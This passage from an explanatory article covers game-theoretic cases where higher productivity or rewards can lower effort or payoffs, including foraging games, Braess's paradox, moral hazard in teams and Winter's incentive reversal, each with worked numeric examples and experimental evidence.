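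Some groups also divide the roles. Most of the grackles that Morand-Ferron and colleagues tracked used both tactics, but Aplin and Morand-Ferron (2017), in *Stable producer–scrounger dynamics in wild birds*, found great tits that specialised in one or the other for three years. Fixed roles wouldn't prevent the fall in average food in the three-animal example. With *s* = 0.2, two animals would produce when γ is between 0.25 and 0.5, one would produce between 0.5 and 0.875, and average food would stay below 1.25 throughout. Whatever the others do, each animal does best by producing when γ is just below 0.25 and by scrounging when it is just above 0.875, so the drop in average food from 1.25 to 0.875 doesn't depend on how the animals coordinate.

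These experiments mostly changed the cost of a tactic, whereas Vacus and Korman's prediction is about changes in the amount of food, for which the evidence is more limited. Koops and Giraldeau (1996), in *Producer–scrounger foraging games in starlings*, found that starlings in an aviary scrounged more when the density of food clumps was higher. Vickery's formula predicts no such change, because it doesn't include the rate at which producers find food. Koops and Giraldeau suggest that the starlings were avoiding risk, since scrounging provides a steadier supply. An animal that avoids risk in this way values extra food less when it already has plenty, so the result doesn't clearly show what happens without satiation. More scrounging also doesn't by itself mean that each bird eats less, because there is more food to share.

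Yeast provides a closer parallel to the two kinds of fruit. Yeast cells can live on glucose, which is ready to use, or on sucrose, which they must first break down with an enzyme called invertase. Making invertase uses a cell's resources, and its neighbours can consume much of the sugar it releases. *Excessive abundance of common resources deters social responsibility* (Chen and Perc, 2014) describes experiments in which adding glucose helped the cells that make no invertase to spread, sometimes until the producers died out. As producers became rarer, the population got less sugar from sucrose. Glucose corresponds to the low-hanging fruit, but payoffs would fall only if the population lost more sugar from sucrose than it gained from the added glucose. Chen and Perc also built a model in which abundance destroys cooperation. The model doesn't settle whether satiation is necessary, because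 it caps what each player can receive on the grounds that an individual needs only so much.

Animals don't always change how hard they search, either. In *Scrounging marmosets eat more when the finders share is low*, a smaller finder's share gave scroungers more to eat without altering their searching effort. *Scrounging by foragers can resolve the paradox of enrichment* points out that most producer–scrounger experiments used only one type of food. Learning what each tactic is worth is probably harder when there are several types. The foraging game needs two types to produce a fall in payoffs, so a flock that reaches the equilibrium with one type of seed provides only indirect support.

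### Bigger prizes, new roads and more options

Payoffs can also fall without satiation in situations where nobody is free-riding. One is the Hawk–Dove game, in which each animal fights with probability *V*/*C* as long as the prize *V* is worth less than the cost *C* of an injury. A dove gets nothing if it meets a hawk and *V*/2 on average if it meets another dove, so its expected payoff is

(*V*/2)(1 − *V*/*C*).

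In equilibrium, hawks get this payoff too. It rises until the prize, *V*, is worth half the loss from an injury, *C*, and then falls to zero as *V* approaches *C*. If *C* is 10, a prize of 5 gives each animal 1.25 on average and a prize of 8 gives it only 0.80. The payoff falls because an animal's average share of the prize grows in proportion to *V*, while its average loss from injuries, *V*²/(2*C*), grows with the square of *V*.

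Fixed roles make more difference here than in the foraging game. If one animal always fights and the other always yields, neither gets hurt and the average payoff is *V*/2, which rises with the prize. This stops working when *V* exceeds *C*, because an animal then does better by fighting even if it expects its opponent to fight. At that point the average payoff falls from about *C*/2 to almost nothing.

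Vacus and Korman compare their result to Braess's paradox, which Dietrich Braess described in 1968. The paradox is that adding a road to a network can make everyone's journey longer. Suppose 2,000 drivers travel from one town to another by either of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 25 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. The drivers divide evenly, so each narrow road carries 1,000 cars and takes 10 minutes, and every journey takes 35 minutes.

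Now the authorities build a short link between the routes, so drivers can take both narrow roads and skip the wide ones. Even with all 2,000 cars on it, a narrow road takes only 20 minutes, less than a wide one. Every driver therefore uses both narrow roads, whatever the others do, and every journey lasts 40 minutes. If they all ignored the link, each would save 5 minutes, but any one of them could then save time by using it.

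Braess's paradox is similar in kind to the foraging game, although the drivers get a new option while the animals only get more fruit. A link so slow that nobody uses it is equivalent to no link, so building the link amounts to speeding up a very slow one. In both cases, the improvement would harm nobody if everyone carried on as before. It does harm because it makes an action more attractive to each individual, while most of the harm from that action falls on others. A driver who switches to a second narrow road slows down everyone already on it, just as an animal that stops producing leaves less food for the rest.

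*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) shows that distrust can have a similar result. In its model, one person knows which policies are feasible and proposes one, and another approves or rejects it, often without being able to judge it. The two could be a division manager proposing a project and a chief executive deciding whether to approve it. In the paper's main example, a project is worth *x* to the manager and 2 − *x* to the executive, where *x* is random and averages 1. A project picked at random is therefore good for both on average. But the manager will want to propose the project with the highest *x*, which is likely to be higher when there are more projects to choose from.

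Suppose first that the executive can never judge a project. With two feasible projects, the best one for the manager is worth an average of 1.5 to the manager and 0.5 to the executive, who approves it. With four, the averages are 2.08 and −0.08, so the executive rejects it and both payoffs fall to zero.

The trap persists if the executive can sometimes tell what a project is worth. Ali and colleagues work through a case with eight projects and a one-in-four chance that the executive can judge the proposal. This chance gives the manager a reason to be moderate, because an informed executive would reject a selfish proposal. But if the executive approved every proposal she couldn't judge, the manager would be selfish too often for approval to be wise. If she rejected them all, the manager would gain nothing from selfish proposals, and she would do better to approve. In equilibrium, she approves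 about 17% of the proposals she can't judge. Although 84% of the manager's proposals would benefit both of them, only 34% of all proposals are approved.

The average payoffs are 0.58 for the manager and 0.10 for the executive. If the manager could commit to proposing only projects that benefit both, they would get 1.47 and 0.53. Even picking a project at random would be better for both, at 0.90 and 1.03, because the executive would have no reason to be suspicious.

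Ali and colleagues also consider a version in which the manager has to search for projects. In what they call a "productivity paradox", both the manager and the executive can be worse off when the manager is better at finding projects. The loss comes from good projects that the executive turns down because she can't tell them from bad ones. The manager doesn't respond to greater capacity by producing less, as the workers and the animals do.

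## What do the standard models of moral hazard in teams predict?

Economists studied free-riding at work, under the name of moral hazard in teams, long before the Company game. Moral hazard arises when one person's effort affects others who can't observe it. The best-known models predict that people who share what they produce will make too little effort. They also predict that as people's capacity to produce grows, output and payoffs will still rise, but the team will fall further short of what it could have made.

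### When nobody can tell who did what

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz described the problem in 1972. They used "team production" in its narrower sense, for work whose output is "not a sum of separable outputs of each cooperating resource" (quoted in *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, a survey of the theory of group incentives by Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024). An owner therefore can't pay people for their own contributions.

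Suppose that Marta and Owen resign and open a design studio together, and that every extra unit of money is now worth its face value to them. The studio's revenue is 10 times their combined effort, so its production capacity is 10. Nobody can tell how much each of them brought in. For either of them, making an effort of *e* is as unpleasant as losing *e*²/2 units of money, so each additional unit of effort is more unpleasant than the last.

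One more unit of effort brings in 10 and costs about *e*, so it is worth making as long as *e* is below 10. If both choose an effort of 10, revenue is 200 and each has a payoff of 100 − 50 = 50. But because they split the revenue equally, each keeps only 5 of the 10 that an extra unit of effort brings in, and so stops at an effort of 5. Revenue is then 100, and each has a payoff of 50 − 12.5 = 37.5.

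Alchian and Demsetz's solution is to have a boss watch the workers. She could pay Marta and Owen 50 each for an effort of 10, just enough to compensate them for it, and keep the remaining 100. Keeping this residual gives her a reason to watch carefully. If her attention lapses and Owen's effort slips to 9, revenue drops by 10 and she bears the whole loss.

Watching people is expensive, though. Fleckinger and colleagues note that this account also fails to explain why outside shareholders, who know little about who does what, own so many companies.

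### Why no way of splitting the revenue works

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) proved that the partners can't do without a boss, however they divide the money.

Take a team of *n* members who can observe only their total output, *x*. A sharing rule gives member *i* an amount *s*ᵢ(*x*), and these amounts always add up to *x*, so the team pays out everything it makes. (The *s*ᵢ here are amounts of money, not the own-output weight *s*.) Each member values money at face value and bears an effort cost *v*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ). Efficient effort makes output minus the total cost of effort as large as possible. For each member, it satisfies

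∂*x*/∂*e*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ′(*e*ᵢ),

where the left-hand side is what a little more effort adds to the team's output and the right-hand side is what it costs. But a member who chooses freely counts only the money that reaches his or her own pocket:

*s*ᵢ′(*x*) · ∂*x*/∂*e*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ′(*e*ᵢ).

The two conditions agree only if *s*ᵢ′(*x*) = 1 for every member *i*, which means that each member receives the whole of any extra unit of output. But the payments add up to *x*, so the marginal shares *s*ᵢ′(*x*) add up to one. With two or more members, the shares can't all equal one, so efficient effort is not an equilibrium.

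In the lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams*, Border (2004) points out that this argument covers only differentiable rules, in which pay changes smoothly with output. A team might prefer a rule with a sudden jump, such as a bonus for reaching a target. The full proof also covers such rules, and the studio example shows how.

Suppose both partners are supposed to exert effort of 10, but revenue is 190 instead of 200. One of them has cut their effort to 9 and saved 9.5 in effort costs. Nobody knows which one, so the rule can deter both only if it reduces each partner's pay by at least 9.5, or 19 in total, but revenue has fallen by only 10. For smaller and smaller cuts in effort, the total penalty needed approaches twice the fall in revenue, or *n* times the fall in a team of *n*. A team that always pays out all its revenue cannot impose such a penalty, because total pay falls only as much as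 revenue does.

### An outsider who profits from failure

Some of the money therefore has to leave the team when output falls short. Holmström (2016) explains in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that when luck plays no part, an employer can get the right effort from a single worker by paying a fixed wage only if the worker reaches a target. His remedy for teams extends this idea by paying nobody if the team misses its target.

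In the studio, each partner might receive 90 if revenue reaches 200 and nothing otherwise. As long as Owen makes an effort of 10, Marta gets 90 − 50 = 40 by doing the same and at best zero by doing less. An outsider takes the remaining 20 if revenue reaches 200 and all of the revenue if it falls short. Without the outsider, the partners would abandon the agreement when revenue was, say, 190 and share it between them.

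This gives a different reason for firms to have owners. In Alchian and Demsetz's account, the boss is useful because she monitors the workers. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* stresses that, in Holmström's account, shareholders are useful even if they monitor nobody, because their claim on the profit means that the team needn't receive all of it. Holmström concluded that firms whose owners and workers are partly different people have an advantage over partnerships.

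Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, observes that this remedy makes the outsider want the team to fail. If Owen's effort falls to 9, the outsider collects 190 instead of 20. The outsider could offer Owen 100 to let this happen, and both would be better off at Marta's expense.

There are other equilibria. If Owen does nothing, Marta would need an effort of 20 to reach the target alone. This would cost her 200 for a payment of 90, so she does nothing either. If Owen makes an effort of 7, Marta makes up the difference with an effort of 13. Her payoff is then 5.5 and his is 65.5. The studio still reaches its target, but Owen free-rides more successfully than he could under an equal split.

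### Ways around the theorem

Teams that pay out all their output to members can sometimes still get efficient effort if one of the theorem's assumptions fails. Rasmusen drops the assumption that members are indifferent to risk. Members who dislike risk can agree to hold a lottery whenever output falls short. In what Rasmusen calls a "massacre" contract, one randomly chosen member takes all the output and everyone else pays that member a penalty. The lottery gives each member the same average payoff as an equal split, so it adds no deterrent for someone who is indifferent to risk. But members who dislike risk enough, or have enough to lose, will work to avoid it.

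Rasmusen proved this for a family of utility functions that includes 1 − *e*⁻²ˣ, which Vacus and Korman used. A team whose utility has the curvature that makes workers shirk in the Company game can therefore be kept working hard by a contract that threatens severe enough penalties, at least when output doesn't depend on chance.

Measuring output along several dimensions can also make efficiency possible. Battaglini's *Joint Production in Teams* shows that an efficient rule that pays out everything generally exists if and only if the number of measurable dimensions exceeds the total number of effort choices in the team divided by *n* − 1. Two dimensions are therefore enough for a team of three or more whose members each make one effort choice.

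According to *How to share it out* (2017), even a noisy ranking of who worked hardest can be enough to counter free-riding, and many organisations already collect such rankings. The team can give a larger share to members near the top, so that working harder increases a member's share as well as the team's total output.

Fleckinger and colleagues also point to production in which every member is indispensable. If the studio's revenue were 10 times the lower of the two efforts, both partners would have to work harder to raise it. The efficient effort would be 5 each, and an equal split of revenue would be enough to sustain it.

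### What better tools do to the studio

The theorem compares a team's output with the best it could do at a given capacity. To find out what happens when capacity rises, let the studio have *n* partners and a capacity of γ. Its output is γ times total effort, the partners split it equally, and effort costs *e*²/2 as before. Partner *i*'s payoff is

γ(*e*₁ + … + *e*ₙ)/*n* − *e*ᵢ²/2.

An additional unit of effort earns the partner γ/*n* and costs *e*ᵢ, so each chooses an effort of γ/*n* whatever the others do. Total output is then *n* · γ · γ/*n* = γ², and each partner's payoff is

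γ²/*n* − γ²/(2*n*²) = γ²(2*n* − 1)/(2*n*²).

Efficient effort would be γ, for an output of *n*γ² and a payoff of γ²/2 each.

| Partners | Capacity, γ | Effort each | Output | Efficient output | Payoff each | Efficient payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 100 | 200 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 144 | 288 | 54 | 72 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 9.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 12 | 1.2 | 144 | 1,440 | 13.7 | 72 |

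Tools that are 20% better raise output by 44%, because everyone also works 20% harder. Free-riding is severe in the ten-person team, which produces no more than two people would. Greater capacity doesn't make free-riding relatively worse, because the team always produces one *n*th of the efficient output, but the absolute shortfall, (*n* − 1)γ², does grow. For two partners, the 20% improvement raises it from 100 to 144.

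The result doesn't depend on exactly how unpleasant effort is, as long as each additional unit is more unpleasant than the last. A higher γ then makes everyone work harder, which also benefits their colleagues.

Greater productivity also raises effort, output and payoffs in a recent model. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Yu and Pant, 2026) defines output as ωE^β, where ω is productivity and E is total effort. If β is below one, each additional unit of effort adds less output than the last. With equal shares and the studio's effort cost, each of the *n* members exerts effort of (ωβ)^(1/(2 − β))/*n*, which increases with ω.

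Yu and Pant focus mainly on loyalty, which makes people contribute more because they care about the team's success or find working for it less tiring. Holmström proved that team members work less than is efficient, so Yu and Pant overstate his result when they describe it as "universal shirking". The two partners in the studio, for example, each do half the efficient amount of work.

### Which differences from the Company game matter?

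In both the studio and the Company game, people share what they produce, but better tools can hurt only in the Company game. Four differences between the two might explain why.

| | Company game | Standard team model |
|---|---|---|
| What the pay rule can use | Each worker's output | Only total output |
| Value of extra pay | Falls as pay rises | Constant |
| Effort | Two levels | Any amount |
| Employer with a profit | None | None in a partnership; an outsider in Holmström's remedy |

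Whether the firm can observe each worker's output matters little. In the two-worker Company game, an own-output weight of one-half gives both workers the average of their outputs, so the firm needs to know only the total. Marta and Owen's old employer paid them this way, and better tools still left them worse off. Vacus and Korman's proof for exponential utility covers this case as well as those in which the firm must observe each worker's output.

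Adding satiation to the standard model isn't enough to make output fall. Better tools may lead satiated partners, like the lone worker who could choose any amount of effort, to work less, but not so much less that output drops. If output did drop, each partner would be working less and earning less than before, so a little more effort would be easier and worth more to them.

Payoffs can't fall either. If the partners respond to better tools by working less, they earn more for less effort. If they respond by working more, each could have kept their old effort level and still benefited from the better tools and their colleagues' extra work, so the effort they chose instead must be at least as good for them.

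Suppose, as an extreme case, that Marta and Owen place no value on money beyond the 50 each earned in the studio with a capacity of 10. When capacity rises to 12, each can cut effort from 5 to about 4.2 and still earn 50. If they divide the work evenly, revenue stays at 100 and each one's payoff rises from 37.5 to 41.3.

The Company game doesn't allow this kind of adjustment. A worker who would like to do slightly less has to stop making an effort altogether, which greatly reduces the colleague's payoff. Under equal sharing, payoffs can therefore fall only if there is satiation and effort comes in large steps. Whether such steps are realistic depends on the job. A salesperson can make one fewer call, but someone offered a difficult project may only be able to accept or decline it.

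The Company game has no employer, so it is more like a partnership than its name suggests. Vacus and Korman scale each worker's pay to equal a weighted average of the workers' outputs, and these payments add up to total output. An owner might be taking a fixed cut before the scaling, but no one in the model sets the pay rule or changes it when capacity rises.

### Holmström's theorem is not the cause

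Holmström's theorem does not explain the result of the Company game, although in both the game and the problem he identified, people hold back because others get part of what they produce.

Before their payoffs fell, Marta and Owen lost nothing to free-riding, because their equilibrium with the old tools was efficient. Both worked, for a combined payoff of 16, compared with 13 if only one had worked and 10 if neither had. An equal split of everything they made was enough to sustain this equilibrium, which the theorem would rule out if they could adjust their effort in small steps. Because each could only work or not work, half of what one person's effort added was enough to cover its cost.

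The firm in the Company game also doesn't have to give workers a weak incentive. It can see what each worker makes, so it could set *s* = 1 and pay them for their own output. Each worker would then have a marginal share of one in what they produce, and the firm would still pay out exactly what the team made. Holmström's partners can't do this because they don't know who made what.

A team can have Holmström's problem without reverse correlation. The clearest example is the linear version of the Company game, which has ordinary free-riding over a range of capacities, but payoffs never fall as capacity rises, and free-riding eventually disappears. In the studio, free-riding never disappears, and payoffs still never fall.

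### What if an employer chooses the pay?

Standard theory gives an employer little reason to adopt the Company game's pay rule. Under the informativeness principle in Holmström's lecture, an additional signal is worth using in a worker's pay if and only if it provides more information about what that worker did. In the Company game, a colleague's output depends only on that colleague's effort and luck, so it provides no information about what anyone else did.

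Fleckinger and colleagues likewise find that, in their model, collective rewards are best when one worker's effort helps another succeed, or when one tends to do well when the other does badly. Otherwise, paying each worker individually does at least as well. Partners with no employer may also share rewards to reduce the effect of luck on their incomes, but an employer who can bear the risk can do that by paying a steadier wage.

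The survey doesn't establish whether an employer would stop output from falling, because it assumes that the employer always wants everyone to work and examines the cheapest way to achieve this. If we drop that assumption but keep the rest of the basic model, output can fall.

In a model with one worker, the worker succeeds with probability *p*₁ after making an effort and *p*₀ otherwise. Success is worth γ to the employer, effort costs the worker *c*, and pay can't be negative. The smallest bonus for success that makes effort worthwhile is *c*/(*p*₁ − *p*₀).

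Suppose the worker succeeds with probability *p*₁ = 0.8 with effort and *p*₀ = 0.4 without it, and the cost of effort is *c* = 2. The bonus for success is then 5, which costs the employer 4 on average when the worker makes the effort. If success brings in revenue γ, effort raises expected revenue by 0.4γ, so the bonus is worth offering when γ exceeds 10. Better tools that only raise γ therefore make the employer more willing to pay for effort, and output can only rise. Once the employer offers the bonus, the worker's average payoff is 2, however large γ becomes. Higher capacity wouldn't satiate the worker either, because the bonus doesn't grow with it.

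The outcome differs if better tools mainly help people who aren't trying. Suppose γ is 12 and new software raises the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.9 with effort and from 0.4 to 0.6 without it.

| | Before | After, with a bonus | After, without a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for success | 5 | 6.67 | – |
| Expected output | 9.6 | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| Employer's expected profit | 5.6 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
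| Worker's payoff | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Success has become weaker evidence of effort, so motivating the worker takes a larger bonus, which the employer has to pay more often. The employer therefore earns more by dropping the bonus. Expected output then falls by a quarter, from 9.6 to 7.2, and the worker's payoff falls from 2 to zero. The employer gains 1.6, so their combined payoff falls by 0.4, even though effort would still produce more than it costs.

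This can happen even with a single worker who always wants more and has no colleagues to free-ride on. As in the foraging game, the improvement has to favour shirkers, but here the employer stops paying a bonus for effort and the worker, as one would expect, makes less of it. In the incentive reversal that Eyal Winter discovered, by contrast, fewer people make an effort after their rewards go up.

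## Can cheaper effort or higher rewards backfire too?

Higher rewards can reduce effort if team members act one after another and can see what the others have already done. Winter (2009), in *Incentive Reversal*, showed that this can happen even when people value every extra unit of pay equally and don't mind risk, so the effect doesn't depend on people feeling they have enough.

Suppose Marta designs a product and Owen then builds it. Each can make an effort, at a cost of 1, or shirk. The product has no chance of success if both shirk, a 0.4 chance if one makes an effort and a 0.9 chance if both do. Before he starts, Owen sees whether Marta made an effort, but their employer can tell only whether the product succeeded. The employer pays each of them a fixed reward if it did and nothing if it didn't.

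The rewards are 1.8 for Marta and 2.4 for Owen. If Marta has worked, Owen's effort raises the chance of success by 0.5, which is worth 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2 to him, so he works. If she has shirked, his effort raises it by only 0.4, which is worth 0.96, so he shirks too. Marta can foresee that Owen will copy her. She gets 0.9 × 1.8 − 1 = 0.62 if she works and nothing if she doesn't, so both work.

Now the employer raises Marta's reward to 1.9 and Owen's to 2.6. Owen's effort is worth 0.4 × 2.6 = 1.04 to him even if Marta has shirked, so he works whatever she does. Marta gets 0.71 if she works and 0.4 × 1.9 = 0.76 if she shirks, so she shirks, and the chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.4.

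Reducing the cost of effort does the same damage. If the employer keeps the original rewards but new tools cut that cost from 1 to 0.93, Owen again finds it worthwhile to work alone, and Marta again shirks.

| | Original terms | Higher rewards | Cheaper effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, Marta and Owen | 1.8 and 2.4 | 1.9 and 2.6 | 1.8 and 2.4 |
| Cost of effort | 1 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Owen's net gain from effort if Marta works | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
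| Owen's net gain from effort if Marta shirks | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Who works | Both | Owen | Owen |
| Chance of success | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Marta's payoff | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Owen's payoff | 1.16 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The direct benefit of Marta's effort was always less than its cost. On the original terms, if Owen works, her effort adds 0.5 to the chance of success, which is worth 0.9 to her, but the effort costs her 1. She worked because Owen would have stopped if she hadn't, and the chance of success would have dropped from 0.9 to zero. Once Owen works regardless of what she does, she gains only the direct benefit, which is too small to justify the effort.

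Both decisions depend on the size of the reward relative to the cost of effort. So if Marta and Owen receive fixed shares of the revenue from a successful product, tools that make a success more valuable have the same effect as a raise. An increase of less than 4% changes nobody's behaviour, but an increase of between about 4% and 11% makes Marta shirk. Above 11%, the direct benefit of her effort exceeds its cost, and both of them work again. The harm occurs only within a range of capacities, as in the Company game.

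### Who gains and who loses

Marta always gains when she stops working, because otherwise she would have kept working, but Owen loses the benefit of her effort. Their combined payoff falls from 1.78 to 0.80 after the raise and to 0.75 after effort becomes cheaper. In the Company game's mixed equilibrium, however, both workers lose.

The employer loses as well. Its average payout falls from 3.78 to 1.80 after the raise, but this saving makes up for the lost successes only if a success is worth less than 3.96. A success worth that little wouldn't have covered the original rewards, which totaled 4.2.

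A larger raise can compensate the second worker when the first stops working. In a lecture on the theory, *Incentive Reversal* (Winter, 2024), the project succeeds with probability 0.81 if nobody works, 0.9 if one worker does and 1 if both do. Effort again costs 1, and rewards of 5.5 and 11 get both to work. When the employer raises both rewards by 15%, the first worker stops. The first worker's payoff rises from 4.5 to 5.7 and the second's from 10 to 10.4. The employer pays 17.1 on average instead of 16.5, and the project's probability of success falls from 1 to 0.9.

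### When is reversal possible?

Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the chances of success when nobody, one agent or both agents make an effort. Winter's theorem for two agents is that some pair of rewards and some increase in both of them will produce a reversal if and only if

*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *p*₁ − *p*₀.

One agent's effort must add more when the other also works, which economists call complementarity. In the example, the first effort adds 0.4 and the second adds 0.5.

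Complementarity is enough because it guarantees a range of rewards in which Owen copies Marta. If *c* is the cost of effort, this range lies between *c*/(*p*₂ − *p*₁) and *c*/(*p*₁ − *p*₀), or between 2 and 2.5 here. Above it, he works whatever she does. When Marta's own reward lies between *c*/(*p*₂ − *p*₀) and *c*/(*p*₂ − *p*₁), or between 1.11 and 2, she works if Owen copies her but shirks if he works regardless. A reversal therefore happens whenever Owen's reward rises past 2.5 from within his range while Marta's rises within hers.

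Complementarity is also necessary for a raise to reduce total effort. A raise never makes Owen less willing to work after a given choice by Marta. If both worked before the raise and one then stops, it must be Marta, because Owen would still work if she did. She would keep working for the larger reward if Owen's response to shirking were unchanged, so that response must have changed from shirking to working. Before the raise, then, he worked only if she did, which means that his effort was worth more than *c* after hers and less than *c* without it, so their efforts must be complementary. If only one of them worked before the raise, it may lead Owen to take over from Marta, but it can't leave the project with nobody working.

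This condition separates Winter's effect from satiation. Satiation makes colleagues' efforts substitutes, because a worker who already benefits from a colleague's output has less use for more pay. Winter's effect requires efforts to be complements, so it can't occur in the linear version of the Company game or in the design studio, where one person's effort adds the same amount whatever the other does, even if the workers there take turns and watch each other.

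For larger teams, Winter proved that a project is immune to reversal if and only if it has decreasing returns, meaning each additional effort adds no more than the one before. If returns increase throughout, there are rewards at which everyone works and higher rewards at which only one person does.

### Why it matters that effort is visible

If Owen can't see what Marta does, her effort can't influence his. She then shirks at both levels of reward, because the direct benefit to her of working is at most 0.95 and the cost is 1. Owen shirks at the lower rewards and works at the higher ones. The raise therefore increases the chance of success from zero to 0.4, whereas it reduced the chance from 0.9 to 0.4 when Owen could see Marta's effort.

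Visibility thus made the team productive in the first place. Steiger and Zultan (2011) describe the same motive in groups generally, where people who act early may cooperate more to encourage those who act later. Winter applies the point to fundraising. If a cause needs a minimum sum and the fundraiser approaches donors in turn, early donors may give because later ones would otherwise hold back. If a campaign makes the cause so attractive that the later donors will give anyway, the early ones may keep their money.

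Better technology can have this effect even if rewards and the cost of effort stay the same. Suppose new equipment multiplies each chance of success by 1.06, so that one effort gives a chance of 0.424 and two give 0.954. Every effort now adds more than it used to. With the original rewards of 1.8 and 2.4, Owen's effort is worth 1.02 to him even if Marta shirks, so he works either way. Marta's direct benefit from working is only 0.95, so she shirks, and the project's chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.424.

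Smirnov and Wait (2016), in *Technology, team production and incentives*, prove the stronger result that when pay depends on team output, an improvement in technology can lead every member to reduce their effort, including the last to act. If members act at the same time, this can happen only if the improvement lowers the return on at least one member's extra effort, as software does when it mainly helps people who aren't trying. If they act in sequence, it can happen even when the improvement raises the return on everyone's effort.

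### Do people respond this way?

*Can Higher Bonuses Lead to Less Effort?* (Klor et al., 2014), which Winter co-wrote, reported two experiments that supported the theory. *An Experimental Study of Incentive Reversal in Sequential and Simultaneous Games* (Jalali, Nasrollahi and Hatefi Madjumerd, 2019) later repeated the design with students in Iran, using three two-player games from Klor et al. In these games, each player receives a reward for every unit the two produce together, and luck plays no part. In the table, the first number in each pair belongs to the first player.

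| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with 0, 1 and 2 efforts | 30, 60, 100 | 70, 80, 100 | 50, 70, 100 |
| Cost of effort | 2,500 and 1,100 | 1,000 and 400 | 1,000 and 1,000 |
| Lower rewards per unit | 48 and 31 | 35 and 35 | 28 and 43 |
| Higher rewards per unit | 49 and 51 | 40 and 45 | 31 and 60 |
| Predicted output if the second player sees the first's choice | 100, then 60 | 100, then 80 | 100, then 70 |
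| Predicted output if the players choose at the same time | 30, then 60 | 70, then 80 | 50, then 70 |

According to Jalali and colleagues, Klor et al. found, as predicted, that higher rewards reduced first players' effort and the pairs' performance when the second player could see the first's choice, but not when the two chose at the same time.

The later test had 182 participants, who made 2,184 decisions. Playing order and partners were random, and players learned nothing about the results between rounds. In the sequential games, first players worked 54% of the time when rewards were lower and less than half the time when they were higher. Second players worked more often when rewards were higher. The theory predicts both changes, but the pairs' output did not fall.

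| | Sequential, lower rewards | Sequential, higher rewards | Simultaneous, lower rewards | Simultaneous, higher rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both worked | 95 | 81 | 84 | 92 |
| One worked | 110 | 157 | 124 | 148 |
| Neither worked | 68 | 35 | 65 | 33 |
| Average output | 75.3 | 75.6 | 74.4 | 77.9 |
| Predicted average output | 100 | 70 | 50 | 70 |

Higher rewards made it less common for both players to work in the sequential games and more common in the simultaneous ones. But they also halved the number of cases in which nobody worked, which made up for the loss. The theory predicts a large fall because it assumes that everyone works when rewards are lower. In practice, both players worked in only 95 of 273 cases with lower rewards, so there was much less cooperation to lose.

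The experiment also tested the theory's mechanism, that higher rewards stop second players from copying first players. In the sequential games with lower rewards, second players worked 39 to 47 percentage points more often if the first player had worked. With higher rewards, the difference was between zero and 13 points and never statistically significant. Second players did stop copying, but the size of the change is less certain because elsewhere the paper gives the rates for lower rewards as 63% after effort and 45% after shirking, a difference of only 18 points.

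First players' behaviour is harder to reconcile with the theory. When rewards were higher, they also worked less in the simultaneous games, where they had no influence over the second player to lose. Jalali and colleagues found no significant difference in their regressions between how first players responded to rewards in the two formats. Losing influence therefore can't be the whole reason they worked less.

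### Three people and cheaper effort

Jalali and colleagues' other experiment reduced the cost of effort instead of raising rewards. A team of three starts with 30 shekels, each effort doubles the total, and the members split the result equally. If effort costs the first member 60, the second 55 and the third 25, the third works only if both of the others have. The second therefore works if the first has, and the first works because the other two will then follow. The team makes 240 shekels, so each member receives 80, and their payoffs after subtracting the cost of effort are 20, 25 and 55.

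Now the costs fall to 55, 50 and 5. The third member always works, because working adds at least 10 to that member's share. If the first member has worked, the second gets 80 − 50 = 30 by working and 40 by shirking, so the second shirks. The first would then get 40 − 55 = −15 by working, so the first shirks too. The team makes only 60 shekels, a quarter of what it made before the costs fell, and the payoffs are 20, 20 and 15, which leaves no member better off.

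The students decided in advance what they would do after each possible set of earlier choices. Third members came close to the prediction. After the first two members had shirked, 90% of third members worked when effort was cheap and 22% when it was expensive. Among first members, 21% worked when effort was cheap and 33% when it was expensive. Among second members who knew the first had worked, the proportions were 20% and 40%.

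From these choices, Jalali and colleagues calculated what an average team would do. Cheaper effort reduced the chance that all three members worked from 13% to 4%, but it also reduced the chance that nobody worked from 40% to 6%. Expected output fell from 82.7 to 82.4 shekels. Jalali and colleagues describe this as a decrease in production, but it is less than half of one per cent, and the teams' expected combined payoff rose from 36 to 57 shekels. These numbers should also be treated with some caution, since the text gives 210 participants but the tables give 133 for each level of cost.

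### Fairness and retaliation

Winter's argument assumes that people care only about their own money. A second worker who resents shirking might shirk in response, even at a loss, so the first worker's choice would still influence the second's. In the opening example, after the raise, Owen gives up only 0.04 by shirking when Marta has shirked, and he costs her 0.76. If Marta thinks there is more than about a 7% chance that he will retaliate, she does better to work.

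A large enough raise can still overcome Owen's resentment. If working for a shirker bothers him as much as losing 0.2 units of pay, he copies Marta until his reward reaches 3 instead of 2.5. Such resentment delays the reversal, and prevents it if Marta's own reward has passed 2 by then, because working is then worthwhile for her whatever he does.

In Jalali and colleagues' sequential games with higher rewards, about a fifth of second players who saw the first player shirk retaliated by shirking too, though it cost them money. In an experiment by Gächter et al. in which people contributed to a public good in turn, second movers were similarly willing to punish free-riders but unwilling to reward contributors. But a fifth isn't always enough to deter shirking. If second players always work after seeing effort, a first player who cares only about money will work only if they expect retaliation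 at least 37% of the time in Game 1, 50% in Game 2 and 11% in Game 3.

When rewards are low, it is hard to tell why a second player answers shirking with shirking, since both anger and the wish to earn as much as possible lead to that choice.

Resentment can also cause higher rewards to reduce a team's effort. Winter points out that workers are often reluctant to work when they see colleagues shirking, and that this unspoken threat keeps everyone working. A raise that persuades some people to work regardless of what others do removes the threat. This can happen even if the workers' efforts aren't complementary in production, as long as resentment makes people copy each other.

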